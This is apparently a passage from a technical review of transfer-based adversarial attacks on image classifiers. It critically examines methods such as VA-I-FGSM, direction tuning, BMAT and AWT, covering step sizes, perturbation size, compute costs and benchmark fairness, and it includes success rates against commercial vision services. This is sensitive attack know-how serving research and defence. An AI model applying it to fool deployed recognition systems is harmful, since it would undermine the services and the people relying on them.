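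They began by observing that I-FGSM behaves almost exactly like an attack aimed at the most likely wrong class, although it only tries to move the image away from the true class. Its examples usually end up in a class next to the true one. They suggest that an example transfers better if it ends in a class further away and passes through several wrong classes on the way. They use the larger step to reach a more distant class and the auxiliary gradients to pass through more classes. But the target model receives only the final image, so the classes along the path matter only if they change that image. The experiments count successful attacks but do not record which classes the images passed through or ended in, so they do not test either hypothesis.

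Each iteration of VA-I-FGSM works as follows:

1. Compute the loss gradient for the true class $y$ at the current image and add $\alpha$ times its sign.
2. Draw a fresh random set $A_t$ of wrong classes, the auxiliary labels.
3. For each auxiliary label $a$, compute the loss gradient at the same image and subtract $\alpha$ times its sign.

As a formula:

$$x^{adv}_{t+1} = x^{adv}_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, y)\big) - \alpha \sum_{a \in A_t} \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{adv}_t, a)\big)$$

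The attack clips the image to within $\epsilon$ of the original only after all $T$ iterations. The printed algorithm also does not keep intermediate pixel values in the valid range, so the surrogate may classify an image with pixel values below the valid minimum.

### Counting the steps of one pixel

Zhang, Kuang and colleagues scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so the limit of 16 levels is $\epsilon = 0.0627$. With $T = 20$, the standard step is 0.0031, or 0.8 levels. Their tuned steps are 0.007 for VA-I-FGSM and 0.009 for its combinations with DIM and TIM, which are 2.2 and 2.9 times the standard. Without auxiliary labels, the final position of a pixel depends only on how often its gradient was positive or negative:

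| Signs over 20 iterations | Standard step of 0.0031 | Virtual step of 0.007 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 up, 10 down | 0 | 0 |
| 13 up, 7 down | $0.3\epsilon$ | $0.67\epsilon$ |
| 15 up, 5 down | $0.5\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$, clipped from $1.12\epsilon$ |
| 20 up | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$, clipped from $2.23\epsilon$ |

Late clipping also gives every sign equal weight regardless of order, much as momentum with $\mu = 1$ gives every gradient equal weight, while clipping at every iteration can erase the effect of early signs. Suppose the pixel goes up 15 times in a row and then down five times, in virtual steps of about 1.8 levels. With clipping at every iteration, it reaches the limit of 16 levels at the ninth step, stays there until the downward steps begin, and ends at 7.1. With late clipping, it rises to 26.8 levels, falls to 17.9 and is then clipped to 16. If the five downward steps come first,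 it ends at 16 either way.

In a real attack, the two versions would not keep the same signs, because late clipping lets the attack compute gradients at images outside the limit. The attacker could never submit those images, so they work like lookahead points. The virtual step therefore changes how far pixels end up from their original values, how the attack weighs early gradients against late ones, and where it computes them.

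### What do the auxiliary gradients add?

Let $z_k$ be the surrogate's score for class $k$ before it converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for any label $c$ is:

$$\nabla_x J(x, c) = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_c$$

With one auxiliary label $a$ and no sign function, the sums over all classes cancel:

$$\nabla_x J(x, y) - \nabla_x J(x, a) = \nabla_x z_a - \nabla_x z_y$$

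The attack would raise the score of a random class and lower the score of the true one. Once the image has crossed into a neighbouring class $m$, a plain attack instead pushes it deeper into that class, because the probability $p_m$ is close to 1 and the gradient is roughly $\nabla_x z_m - \nabla_x z_y$. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues observed this behaviour in I-FGSM. With three auxiliary labels, two copies of the sum remain with a minus sign, so the attack pushes the image out of whichever class the surrogate currently predicts.

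This is only approximate, because the attack takes the sign of each gradient before adding the results. Taking the signs separately also makes the steps longer. With three auxiliary labels, a pixel receives four moves of 1.8 levels per iteration, which together shift it by 0, 3.6 or 7.1 levels. Over 20 iterations it could travel 143 levels before the final clip, nearly nine times the limit. A pixel ends at the limit if 45 of its 80 moves are in the same direction, compared with 15 of 20 without auxiliary labels.

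### Results and reversals

I-FGSM examples crafted on Inception-v3 fooled Xception, another convolutional network, 13.8% of the time, while VA-I-FGSM examples made with three auxiliary labels fooled it 41.6% of the time. For attacks crafted on a single surrogate, Zhang, Kuang and colleagues report gains of 12 to 28 percentage points on every target except a ResNeXt with built-in denoising. That network misclassifies 17.9% of the clean images, and no attack raised its error rate above 20%, so hardly any of the examples transferred to it.

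The advantage shrank or reversed for examples crafted on several models together and tested on defended targets. One defence compresses the image as a JPEG before classifying it, and the other resizes and pads it at random.

| Crafted on | Target | I-FGSM | VA-I-FGSM | TIM | VA with TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | 25.4% | 46.2% | 20.9% | 40.2% |
| ResNet-152 | Xception | 19.5% | 46.2% | 18.0% | 37.2% |
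| ResNet-152 | JPEG defence | 14.3% | 33.4% | 19.3% | 35.7% |
| ResNet-152 | Resizing defence | 22.3% | 47.8% | 22.2% | 39.0% |
| Several models | JPEG defence | 47.2% | 50.1% | 57.8% | 48.5% |
| Several models | Resizing defence | 57.7% | 61.8% | 57.4% | 52.6% |

Using several surrogates already makes overfitting less likely, so changing the path has less to correct. The surrogates' combined gradient may also change sign less often, in which case a standard attack would already move many pixels close to the limit. But neither explains why the combination with TIM, the translation-invariant attack, does worse than TIM alone. The settings may be responsible, since Zhang, Kuang and colleagues tuned them on a single surrogate. The combination with TIM uses the largest step and four auxiliary labels, and it sometimes fails on its own surrogate. On Inception-ResNet-v2, it lowers the white-box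 success rate from 96.9% to 78.8%, which the paper describes as slightly inferior.

The baselines, I-FGSM, DIM and TIM, are also weak. None of them uses momentum, although MI-FGSM was already well known. All run for 20 iterations, and plain attacks tend to transfer worse as iterations increase.

Zhang, Kuang and colleagues ran their ablation on the attack combined with TIM. Without auxiliary labels, raising the step from 0.001 to 0.01 increased transfer at first, but transfer then levelled off below the full method's success rate. With the standard step, adding up to four auxiliary labels increased transfer considerably, while further labels helped less and began to reduce white-box success. They conclude that the attack needs both the larger step and the auxiliary labels.

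The first part of the step-size curve is unsurprising because, with a step of 0.001, 20 iterations can move a pixel by at most 5.1 levels, less than a third of the attack's allowance. Above 0.0031, a larger step and late clipping take effect together. The ablation does not separate them because it lacks a control with a step of 0.007 and clipping at every iteration. The runs with auxiliary labels alone do not isolate the change of direction either, because four extra labels let a pixel move by up to 4 levels per iteration, five times the standard step.

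Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024) come a little closer to that control in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. They varied the step from 0.8 to 1.2 times $\epsilon/T$ in seven existing attacks, without late clipping as part of the method. Several of the momentum-based attacks transferred better with the larger step, so a larger step can help without late clipping. But the largest step they tested is well below the 2.2 times $\epsilon/T$ that VA-I-FGSM uses.

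### Is the perturbation simply larger?

Two perturbations with the same limit per pixel can differ greatly in total size. The usual measure of total size is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Within a limit of 16 levels, the norm is greatest when every pixel moves by 16, as nearly all do under FGSM. The virtual step moves more pixels towards the limit, so it increases the $L_2$ norm even if the directions are no better.

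The table shows how strong this effect can be if every gradient sign is an independent coin flip. It gives the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the $L_2$ norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

| Attack | Signs per pixel | Levels per sign | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 20 iterations | 20 | 0.8 | 3.6 levels |
| Virtual step alone | 20 | 1.8 | 7.7 levels |
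| Virtual step, three auxiliary labels | 80 | 1.8 | 11.5 levels |
| FGSM | 1 | 16 | 16 levels |

If gradient signs were random, VA-I-FGSM's perturbation would be more than three times as large as I-FGSM's without containing any useful information. Real gradients are not random, but they change sign often enough for the comparison to matter. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues also noticed that their perturbations were slightly easier to see.

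The size of the perturbation matters a lot on commercial systems. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks to image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. In object classification, misclassification had a correlation above 0.8 with the perturbation's $L_2$ norm, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any pixel. In their regression, FGSM fooled the services about 7 percentage points more often than its iterative counterpart.

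They then tried noise that contained no gradient information at all. They changed every pixel value by 0.1 up or down at random (about 25 levels if values run from 0 to 1) and redrew the noise, up to 1,000 times, until it fooled the surrogate. The services misclassified the images more often than they did in the average attack setting with a ResNet surrogate:

| Service | Average attack setting | Random noise |
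|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |

The average is easy to exceed because three of the nine attack algorithms try to make the perturbation as small as possible. Those three probably also account for some of the correlation, which might be weaker among attacks with the same per-pixel limit. Size also cannot be the only factor, because then MI-FGSM would not transfer better than FGSM.

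VA-I-FGSM's results in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues are roughly what the size explanation would predict. The published averages include ResNet-50, the surrogate. Leaving it out gives the following averages over the 12 unseen targets and defences:

| Attack | Average of 12 targets |
|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 21.7% |
| VA-I-FGSM | 26.7% |
| FGSM | 28.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 33.1% |

VA-I-FGSM gains 5 points over I-FGSM but does worse than a single FGSM step on nine of the 12 targets and better on only two. The original paper has no FGSM baseline, so its large gains over I-FGSM could partly reflect how little of the allowed perturbation I-FGSM uses. To test this, one could enlarge each finished I-FGSM perturbation, within the limit, until its $L_2$ norm matches VA-I-FGSM's, and then compare the two attacks.

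A smaller perturbation can transfer better if its direction is good enough. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses the accumulated gradients to set the step size, as the AdaGrad optimiser does when training networks. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate, this attack transferred to almost all targets better than other attacks without momentum, and the paper reports that its perturbations were also less visible.

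### Large steps that stay within the limit

An attacker can take large steps and stay within the limit by moving the excess to other pixels. The patch-wise attack, which Wang and colleagues include in their benchmark, multiplies the standard step by an amplification factor. When a pixel's running total exceeds the limit, the attack uses a fixed kernel to pass the excess to the surrounding pixels, then clips the image at every iteration. It averages 40.2% on the same 12 targets, 7 points above MI-FGSM, but does worse than MI-FGSM on three of the four vision transformers. Zhang, Yao and Wang also found that its performance fell more than that of other attacks when they made the step too large. Its gains may also depend on changing pixels in patches, so they can't be attributed to step size alone.

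Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, kept the standard real step of 1.6 levels but took ten much shorter steps to choose its direction. From the current image, their attack walks ahead in steps of 0.16 levels and computes a gradient at each one. It then discards the walk, adds the average gradient to the momentum, and moves the real image by 1.6 levels:

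$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_{t,k}$$

where $K = 10$ and $g_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th gradient of the walk. Each of these gradients comes from an NI-FGSM-style lookahead point. With the default settings, the jump to that point follows the accumulated momentum only at the start of the walk and the latest gradient after that. Its length depends on how the code normalises the gradients, as it does in NI-FGSM. Apart from the jump, the walk never goes further than the next real step.

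Yang and colleagues justify the short steps with a theorem about the steepest rise or fall in loss between the image and any point in a surrounding region. The theorem says that the difference between this maximum and the gradient's length cannot shrink as the region grows. This holds because a maximum over a growing set never decreases, and it doesn't show that a long step goes in a worse direction. The experiments are more useful because they compare direction tuning with NI-FGSM at the same number of gradient evaluations. The table gives average success rates over five targets.

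| Surrogate | NI-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6 | NI-FGSM, 100 steps of 0.16 | Direction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.8% | 69.5% | 82.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 70.0% | 87.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 47.4% | 34.3% | 56.6% |

The last two columns use the same short step and the same 100 gradients, so the difference between them comes from how the attack uses the gradients. Suppose that, in an attack without momentum, ten successive gradients at a pixel are of similar size, six positive and four negative. Ten real steps of 0.16 levels would move the pixel by 0.32 levels, while one real step along the average would move it by the full 1.6. Yang and colleagues count this greater distance among the method's advantages. It also gives direction tuning the same confound as the virtual step, although momentum makes the difference in distance smaller.

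Direction tuning also improves the attack's direction. Yang and colleagues measured the angle between the direction each attack followed on ResNet-50 and the gradient of a VGG-16 target. Direction tuning made this angle smaller, which the $L_2$ norm cannot explain.

Small real steps are not always harmful. VMI-FGSM uses variance tuning, which averages gradients over random neighbours. Going from 10 to 100 iterations raised its average success from 84.5% to 89.5% on ResNet-50 and from 80.0% to 86.3% on VGG-16, but by only 0.3 points on Inception-v3. Perhaps small steps mainly hurt when each gradient is noisy enough for successive steps to cancel.

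### Should the step change along the way?

The attacker can also keep the total at $\epsilon$ but divide it unevenly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues slightly improved I-FGSM's transfer this way, using decreasing steps. Such schedules also affect the size of the perturbation. In a ten-iteration attack with exponentially decreasing steps, the first step covers 63% of the limit, or 10.1 levels. If each step's sign were random, the root-mean-square change would be 10.9 levels, compared with 5.1 for ten equal steps. The exponential schedule is therefore closer to FGSM, which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

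Zhang, Yao and Wang tested four decreasing schedules on seven attacks, with VGG-16 as the surrogate and 10,000 images. Scheduling improved all seven attacks only if the attacker chose the best schedule for each, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. With ten iterations, the schedules helped in 21 of the 28 pairings of schedule and attack. The exponential schedule raised the success rate of MI-FGSM from 55.6% to 59.9% but lowered that of the patch-wise attack from 60.2% to 52.1%.

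The gains are smaller still against a tuned baseline. A logarithmic schedule raised VMI-FGSM from 69.5% to 73.9% with default settings, but by only 0.3 points when both versions used their best settings. Tuning alone raised I-FGSM from 36.1% to 51.6%, and the best schedule added another 0.6 points.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried steps that grow. Their attack moves two copies of the image. One, the decoy, follows the latest gradient, and the other, the dual example, follows the average of all the gradients computed on the decoy so far. The attacker submits only the dual example. With a linear schedule over ten iterations, the decoy's steps grow from 0.3 to 2.9 levels, so the first five gradients are computed within 2.9 levels of the clean image. With equal steps, the fifth could be computed 6.4 levels away.

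The combination raised I-FGSM's success by at least 15.7 points, NI-FGSM's by 6.7 and MI-FGSM's by 5.5. The schedule probably contributed little. Of the increasing sequences tested, the logarithmic one worked best and the exponential one worst, so transfer improved as the steps became more equal. Zhang, Yao and Wang later tested the dual example with their own schedules. One version added what they call an ensemble strategy, presumably the averaging of earlier gradients.

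| Attack based on I-FGSM | Without ensemble strategy | With ensemble strategy |
|---|---|---|
| No dual example | 36.1% | – |
| Dual example, equal steps | 48.9% | 62.3% |
| Dual example, logarithmic schedule | 50.6% | 62.9% |
| Dual example, linear schedule | 40.9% | 62.0% |
| Dual example, exponential schedule | 39.3% | 61.9% |

With the ensemble strategy, the choice of step schedule changes attack success by at most one point, while the dual example raises it by 26 points even with equal steps.

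GIMI-FGSM runs five trial iterations of MI-FGSM, then returns to the clean image and keeps only the accumulated momentum. In the same experiments, this raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 55.6% to 60.7% but slightly lowered NI-FGSM's. Zhang, Yao and Wang replaced the trial run with gradients at five random points around the clean image, which raised MI-FGSM to 64.4% and NI-FGSM from 57.4% to 64.8%. As in the PGN ablation, random sampling accounts for much of the apparent benefit of a directed simulated step.

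### Step ratios and known targets

The table compares the simulated and real steps in some of these attacks, in levels per pixel. The virtual step has no separate real step, so the table compares it with the standard step $\epsilon/T$.

| Method | Simulated step | Real or standard step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction tuning, one step of the walk | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Dual example | the decoy's scheduled step | the same | 1 |
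| Virtual step alone | 1.8 to 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Virtual step with one to four auxiliary labels | at most 4.6 to 11.5 | 0.8 | at most 5.7 to 14.3 |
| NI-FGSM, long version of the jump | at most 14.4 | 1.6 | at most 9 |
| VMI-FGSM, random neighbours | at most 24 | 1.6 | at most 15 |
| PGN, random neighbours | at most 48 | 1.6 | at most 30 |
| AWT, weight update | 0.005 up and 0.002 down, as learning rates | 1.6 | no common unit |

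The ratios differ by a factor of 300, so there is no general rule for the size of a simulated step. A method that averages over a wide neighbourhood needs distant points, whereas direction tuning samples the path just ahead. The best settings also depend on the base attack. VA-I-FGSM works best with three auxiliary labels on its own, one when combined with DIM and four when combined with TIM.

Zhang, Kuang and colleagues found these values by crafting examples on Inception-v3 and measuring success on Xception, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152, then reported results on the same three targets. An attacker needs to be able to test on the target to tune this way. The best step in the search was similar for all three targets (0.007 for two and 0.008 for the third), and the gains were also large with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, so tuning does not explain all of the gains. But they kept I-FGSM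 at its standard step throughout, even though the ablation indicates that a plain attack can benefit from a larger one.

The effect of a tuned step can also depend on other settings, such as the number of iterations. With 20 iterations, 0.007 is 2.2 times the standard step. With the ten iterations that most later papers use, it is only 1.1 times, so copying the number without the iteration count leaves almost no virtual step.

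Yang and colleagues likewise chose the number of sampling steps and the inner momentum by measuring success on five target models. Zhang, Yao and Wang raised the average success rate of five existing attacks on Google's vision service from 23.6% to 35.2% just by adjusting settings such as step size and iteration count. Adding all their new tricks then raised it by another 10.8 points, slightly less than the tuning had.

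## What does a simulated step cost in compute?

NI-FGSM looks ahead along the momentum without extra gradient evaluations, needing one per iteration, as MI-FGSM does. Most of the stronger attacks need between eight and several hundred times as many. The table lists the number of gradient evaluations for one image at the usual published settings.

| Attack | Calculation | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
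| MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| I-FGSM, baseline for the virtual step | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| VA-I-FGSM, three auxiliary labels | 20 × (1 + 3) | 80 |
| EMI-FGSM | 10 × 11 | 110 |
| GGS | 10 × 20 | 200 |
| VMI-FGSM | 10 × (1 + 20) | 210 |
| PGN | 10 × 20 × 2 | 400 |
| AFA | 10 × 20 × 4 | 800 |
| RAP, late start | 100 × 1 + 300 × (10 + 1) | 3,400 |

VMI-FGSM computes gradients at 20 neighbouring points at the end of each iteration for use in the next, so the last 20 are never used. Skipping them would reduce the total from 210 gradients to 190.

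RAP's total depends on the number of inner steps. Chen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues list ten, but Niu and colleagues list eight. With eight, the total falls to 100 + 300 × 9 = 2,800. With ten and no late start, it rises to 4,400.

Chen and colleagues may not have run RAP at the settings they list. In their experiments, RAP fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate 76.7% of the time, less often than MI-FGSM (79.9%), which is odd for an attack with 400 iterations. If every attack ran for only ten iterations, RAP would never have taken an inner step, because its late start is at iteration 100.

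The virtual-step attack computes all four gradients at the same image, so they can share a forward pass. It therefore needs 20 forward and 80 backward passes, compared with 20 of each for I-FGSM. If forward and backward passes take equally long, the attack takes 2.5 times as long as I-FGSM, even though it computes four times as many gradients.

### From gradients to seconds

Niu and colleagues timed GGS and PGN on ResNet-50 with 40 samples per iteration instead of 20. GGS needed 400 gradients per image and crafted 2.5 images per second, while PGN needed 800 and crafted 1.3. Both computed about 1,000 gradients per second, so the number of gradients per image predicts their relative speed well.

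Gradient counts predict running time less well for attacks that compute few gradients. MI-FGSM crafted 43.5 images per second on ResNet-50, or only 435 gradients per second, probably because fixed work such as loading images takes up a larger share of its time. Speed also depends on the surrogate. MI-FGSM crafted 52.6 images per second on Inception-v3 but only 27.0 on the vision transformer ViT-B, where the batch size was 32 instead of 64.

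The count also leaves out how much of the work can run in parallel. PGN's 20 neighbours are independent, so a GPU can process them together and finish an iteration in two rounds. Each GGS sample depends on the gradient at the previous one, so one image needs 200 sequential rounds. Crafting a single image with GGS therefore takes longer than you would expect from its count. This matters little for an attacker crafting many images, because the GPU can work on different images at once.

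An attack can use more samples without using more memory if it processes them one after another and keeps only a running sum of their gradients. Zhang and colleagues argue that more samples would require too much memory as well as computation, but their own sampling method keeps such a sum. They report that, on NVIDIA 3090 GPUs, their method uses 412 MB less memory than NCS and takes 0.4 seconds less per example.

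### Why does a model step cost more?

Consider one layer of a network, which multiplies its input $a$ by weights $W$ to give $z = Wa$. If $d$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, the backward pass can compute two things:

$$\nabla_a J = W^\top d, \qquad \nabla_W J = d\,a^\top$$

An attack that changes only the image has to backpropagate a gradient to each layer's input. A model step also needs the gradient for each layer's weights. Each of these gradients takes one product per layer, similar in size to the one in the forward pass. Including the weights therefore raises the total from two products per layer to three, or about 1.5 times the arithmetic per gradient evaluation.

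Computing the weight gradient also takes more memory. The second product uses $a$, so the attacker has to keep every layer's input until the backward pass reaches that layer. The weight gradient is also as large as the weights. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 102 MB in single precision, while the input gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image takes up 0.6 MB.

AWT trains the surrogate on the current example before each PGN iteration, which takes two weight gradients. Each gradient covers both the adversarial image and the clean one, so ten iterations add 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 evaluations with weight gradients to PGN's 400 without them. An evaluation takes three layer products with weight gradients and two without, so AWT adds 40 × 3 = 120 products to PGN's 400 × 2 = 800, or 15% more arithmetic. Chen and colleagues mention the two extra backward passes as a limitation but don't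 report running times or memory use.

PGN with 23 neighbours instead of 20 would use the same amount of arithmetic as AWT. Chen and colleagues do not report that run, but it would probably not match AWT's gains on transformers, because PGN improves only slightly beyond 12 neighbours.

The model step increases compute by a much larger factor when the base attack needs little. The random-resizing attack DIM needs ten gradients, or 20 layer products, and adding AWT's weight updates brings this to 140. The combination gained 5.2 points when transferring from ResNet-50 to Inception-v4. With the same compute, DIM could average seven resized copies at every iteration, but Chen and colleagues do not compare the two.

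### Can a batch of images share one adapted surrogate?

Attackers usually craft many images at once to keep the GPU busy. This is harmless while the surrogate is fixed, but a model step changes the weights for every image in the batch. Suppose the attacker crafts $B$ images together and takes one training step on their average loss. Writing $J_i$ for the loss on image $i$, a Taylor expansion gives its loss after the step:

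$$J_i(\theta') \approx J_i(\theta) - \frac{\eta}{B} \lVert \nabla_\theta J_i \rVert_2^2 - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_\theta J_i \cdot \nabla_\theta J_j$$

The middle term penalises errors that the surrogate can easily unlearn, and it is now $B$ times weaker. The last term penalises errors that image $i$ shares with the rest of the batch. In a batch of 64 images with unrelated weight gradients, each image keeps only 1/64 of the intended penalty. Summing the losses instead of averaging restores the full penalty but also makes the shared term 64 times larger. In both cases, the finished example depends on which other images were in its batch.

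Chen and colleagues acknowledge that different images need different surrogate weights. Liu and colleagues restore BMAT's original weights for each new batch so that one batch doesn't affect the next, but images within a batch can still affect one another.

Giving each image its own surrogate solves the problem but uses more memory. For ResNet-50 and a batch of 64, the copies take up 6.5 GB and their gradients another 6.5 GB. The alternative is to craft one image at a time. With AWT, this need not leave the GPU idle, because all 20 neighbours of an image use the same weights and can be processed as a batch. BMAT's joint steps involve only the adversarial image and the clean one, so less can run in parallel.

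### What would the exact derivative cost?

Differentiating through a model step means computing the gradient of a gradient. The attacker has to keep the whole calculation of the weight update in memory and run another backward pass through it. Memory use grows as steps are added because the attacker needs the layer inputs and weights from every step so far. For ten steps on ResNet-50, the weights alone take about 1 GB.

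An attacker who treats the adapted weights as constant can discard each update's calculation as soon as it is finished. For a single small step, doubling the learning rate makes up for the lost half of the penalty at no cost. A more direct correction is to estimate the missing term from two extra input gradients at slightly shifted weights:

$$M v \approx \frac{\nabla_x J(x, \theta + r v) - \nabla_x J(x, \theta - r v)}{2r}$$

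where $M$ is the matrix of mixed second derivatives, $v$ the weight gradient and $r$ a small number. In Ge and colleagues' timings, approximating PGN's second-derivative term in a similar way made the attack about five times as fast.

BMAT needs second derivatives only to learn its starting perturbation. Liu and colleagues point out that its joint steps take no more backward passes than a plain attack, because one pass computes both gradients. But each pass does more work because it covers two images and computes weight gradients. This takes three layer products per image, or six in total, compared with two for a plain attack.

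To learn the starting perturbation, BMAT solves a system of linear equations:

$$(H + \rho I)\, h = \nabla_\phi F$$

Here $\phi$ is the perturbation after the joint steps, $F$ is minus the pseudo-surrogate's loss, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the joint steps' objective with respect to $\phi$, and $\rho$ is a small number that keeps the system stable. For a 224 by 224 image, $H$ would take up about 91 GB. BMAT avoids storing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which repeatedly refines an estimate of $h$ and needs only products of $H$ with a vector. Each product takes about as much compute as one or two extra gradients, and memory use does not grow with the number of joint steps.

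Liu and colleagues timed BMAT with one to five outer rounds, each containing one to five joint steps and one conjugate-gradient solution. The table's two labels are probably swapped, because as printed, four more rounds, each with its own solution, add only 0.10 seconds, while four more joint steps add 1.22. With the labels reversed, the times fit about 0.03 seconds per joint step and 0.28 per solution. At those rates, three rounds of ten joint steps would take about 0.9 seconds for the joint steps and 0.84 for the solutions, so the conjugate-gradient work nearly doubles the time of the first phase.

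When the number of rounds and the number of joint steps both rise from one to three, the average runtime grows from 8.78 to 9.73 seconds. The paper describes the average runtime as growing from 1.96 to 2.91 seconds, but those figures are the time added to the plain attack's 6.82 seconds.

The overhead looks larger when the attack processes one image at a time. The baseline in the next table combines momentum with random resizing. Liu and colleagues do not name the GPU.

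| Attack on ResNet-50 | Average of ten targets | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39.5% | 0.35 s | 399 MB |
| BMAT, ResNet-50 only | 46.5% | 1.49 s | 1,201 MB |
| BMAT, ResNet-50 only, model steps throughout | 49.3% | 1.62 s | 1,290 MB |
| BMAT with Inception-v3 | 49.4% | 1.56 s | 1,157 MB |

BMAT takes more than four times as long as the baseline and uses three times as much memory. Continuing the model steps in the second phase adds only 0.13 seconds and 89 MB, for a gain of 2.7 points. Using a second model, Inception-v3, as the pseudo-surrogate instead gives almost the same average in slightly less time.

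### Does BMAT win at a matched budget?

Liu and colleagues also compared attacks by number of backward passes. BETAK, an earlier attack partly by the same researchers, learns a starting perturbation from several surrogates.

| Attack | Stated backward passes | Average success | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 10 | 8.2% | 2.68 s | 3.21 GB |
| Plain iterative attack | 40 | 8.0% | 3.15 s | 3.22 GB |
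| RAP | 40 | 5.4% | 3.07 s | 3.75 GB |
| RAP | 400 | 9.7% | 6.91 s | 5.46 GB |
| BETAK | 40 | 12.1% | 6.37 s | 22.69 GB |
| BMAT | 40 | 15.0% | 4.64 s | 7.89 GB |

BMAT has the highest success rate, but the compute budgets are not really equal. Its count of 40 passes matches three rounds of ten joint steps plus ten ordinary steps, which leaves out the conjugate-gradient work. Going from 10 to 40 passes added 0.47 seconds to the plain attack, while BMAT took 1.96 seconds longer than the 10-pass attack. Some of BMAT's extra time may be one-off setup, such as loading the second model.

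The table's two budgets also put RAP at a disadvantage, because its usual settings need at least seven times as many gradients as the larger budget allows. With 40 passes and eight inner steps per iteration, RAP updates the real image only about four times.

The plain attack is a weak baseline because extra iterations do not improve it. An attacker with 40 passes available would do better to average over random neighbours. Variance tuning with three neighbours uses exactly 10 × (1 + 3) = 40 passes, but Liu and colleagues do not include it in this comparison.

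Their main results allow a rough comparison instead. MI-FGSM averaged 20.9% over the ten targets, MI-FGSM with BMAT 29.2%, and VMI-FGSM 28.5%. If each joint step counts as three plain gradients, and the conjugate-gradient work as 28 more joint steps, BMAT used the equivalent of about 180 gradients. VMI-FGSM uses 210 with its usual settings. With similar compute, BMAT did about as well as VMI-FGSM's random sampling, although BMAT also used Inception-v3.

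### More samples or better-placed ones?

The ablation by Niu and colleagues is a much cleaner test, because all three ways of placing samples use 200 gradients. GGS's uphill samples did better than random ones, and samples along the accumulated gradients did worse. Direction tuning likewise beat NI-FGSM when each used 100 gradients. A directed step can therefore improve an attack more than other uses of the same compute, depending on the direction.

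AFA's advantage is harder to judge because the attack computes four gradients per sample. Zhang and colleagues' ablation includes MI-FGSM with 20 plain random samples. The table shows averages over six targets, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM with random samples | 200 | 58.5% |
| PGN | 400 | 63.3% |
| AFA | 800 | 69.0% |
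| RAP | 3,400 | 39.5% |

Each doubling from 200 to 800 adds about 5 points. The ablation has no run with 40 or 80 random samples, so it cannot separate the effect of AFA's flatness penalty from that of its larger compute budget. RAP's result shows that a large budget alone is not enough.

### Transformations and extra surrogates

Random resizing gives the largest improvement relative to its compute in these experiments. DIM transforms the image before each gradient evaluation but adds no evaluations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Niu and colleagues report averages over nine models, including the surrogate, of 36.5% for MI-FGSM and 51.3% for DIM. VMI-FGSM reached 53.8% with about 20 times as many gradients, and RAP reached 52.1% with hundreds of times as many.

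Resizing also improves attacks that already sample heavily. Combining GGS with DIM raised its average from 82.1% to 90.1%, with no extra gradients if the attack resizes each sample once. Combining GGS with PGN doubled the number of gradients and raised the average by about one point. Combining GGS with SIM also reached 90.1%, but SIM's usual five scaled copies of the image would multiply the number of gradients by five.

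Adding a second or third surrogate multiplies the number of gradients by the number of models. Niu and colleagues crafted examples on ResNet-50 alone, on ViT-B alone, and on those two and Inception-v3 together. The table averages results over the six target models that none of these attacks used as a surrogate.

| Attack | Gradients per surrogate | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
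| MI-FGSM | 10 | 28.8% | 40.9% | 52.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 49.2% | 52.2% | 69.8% |
| RAP | 2,800 | 46.4% | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| PGN | 400 | 75.9% | 71.8% | 87.4% |
| GGS | 200 | 81.6% | 80.3% | 94.2% |

MI-FGSM on three surrogates uses 30 gradients and slightly outperforms VMI-FGSM on one surrogate, which uses 210. Adding surrogates is therefore a better use of compute than variance tuning, at least against these targets, most of which are closely related to one of the three surrogates. Extra surrogates do not replace well-placed samples, though, because GGS on one surrogate does far better than MI-FGSM on three. Comparing GGS with seven samples on each of the three surrogates to GGS with 20 samples on one could help show how best to divide about 200 gradients.

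## Do the gains survive fair comparison?

Most papers on transfer attacks use nearly the same test. Researchers take about 1,000 ImageNet images, craft an adversarial example from each on one convolutional surrogate, usually over ten iterations and changing each pixel by at most 16 levels, and count how many fool a handful of public networks. A shared test makes papers easier to compare, but it can still make a new attack look better than it is. Researchers often tune the new attack on the same targets they report results for, and leave older attacks at their default settings. Many targets resemble the surrogate in architecture, nearly all were trained on the same images, and the defences tested are often years old.

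Small gains can also be due to chance. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, although comparing two attacks on the same images narrows it.

### The same settings for everyone

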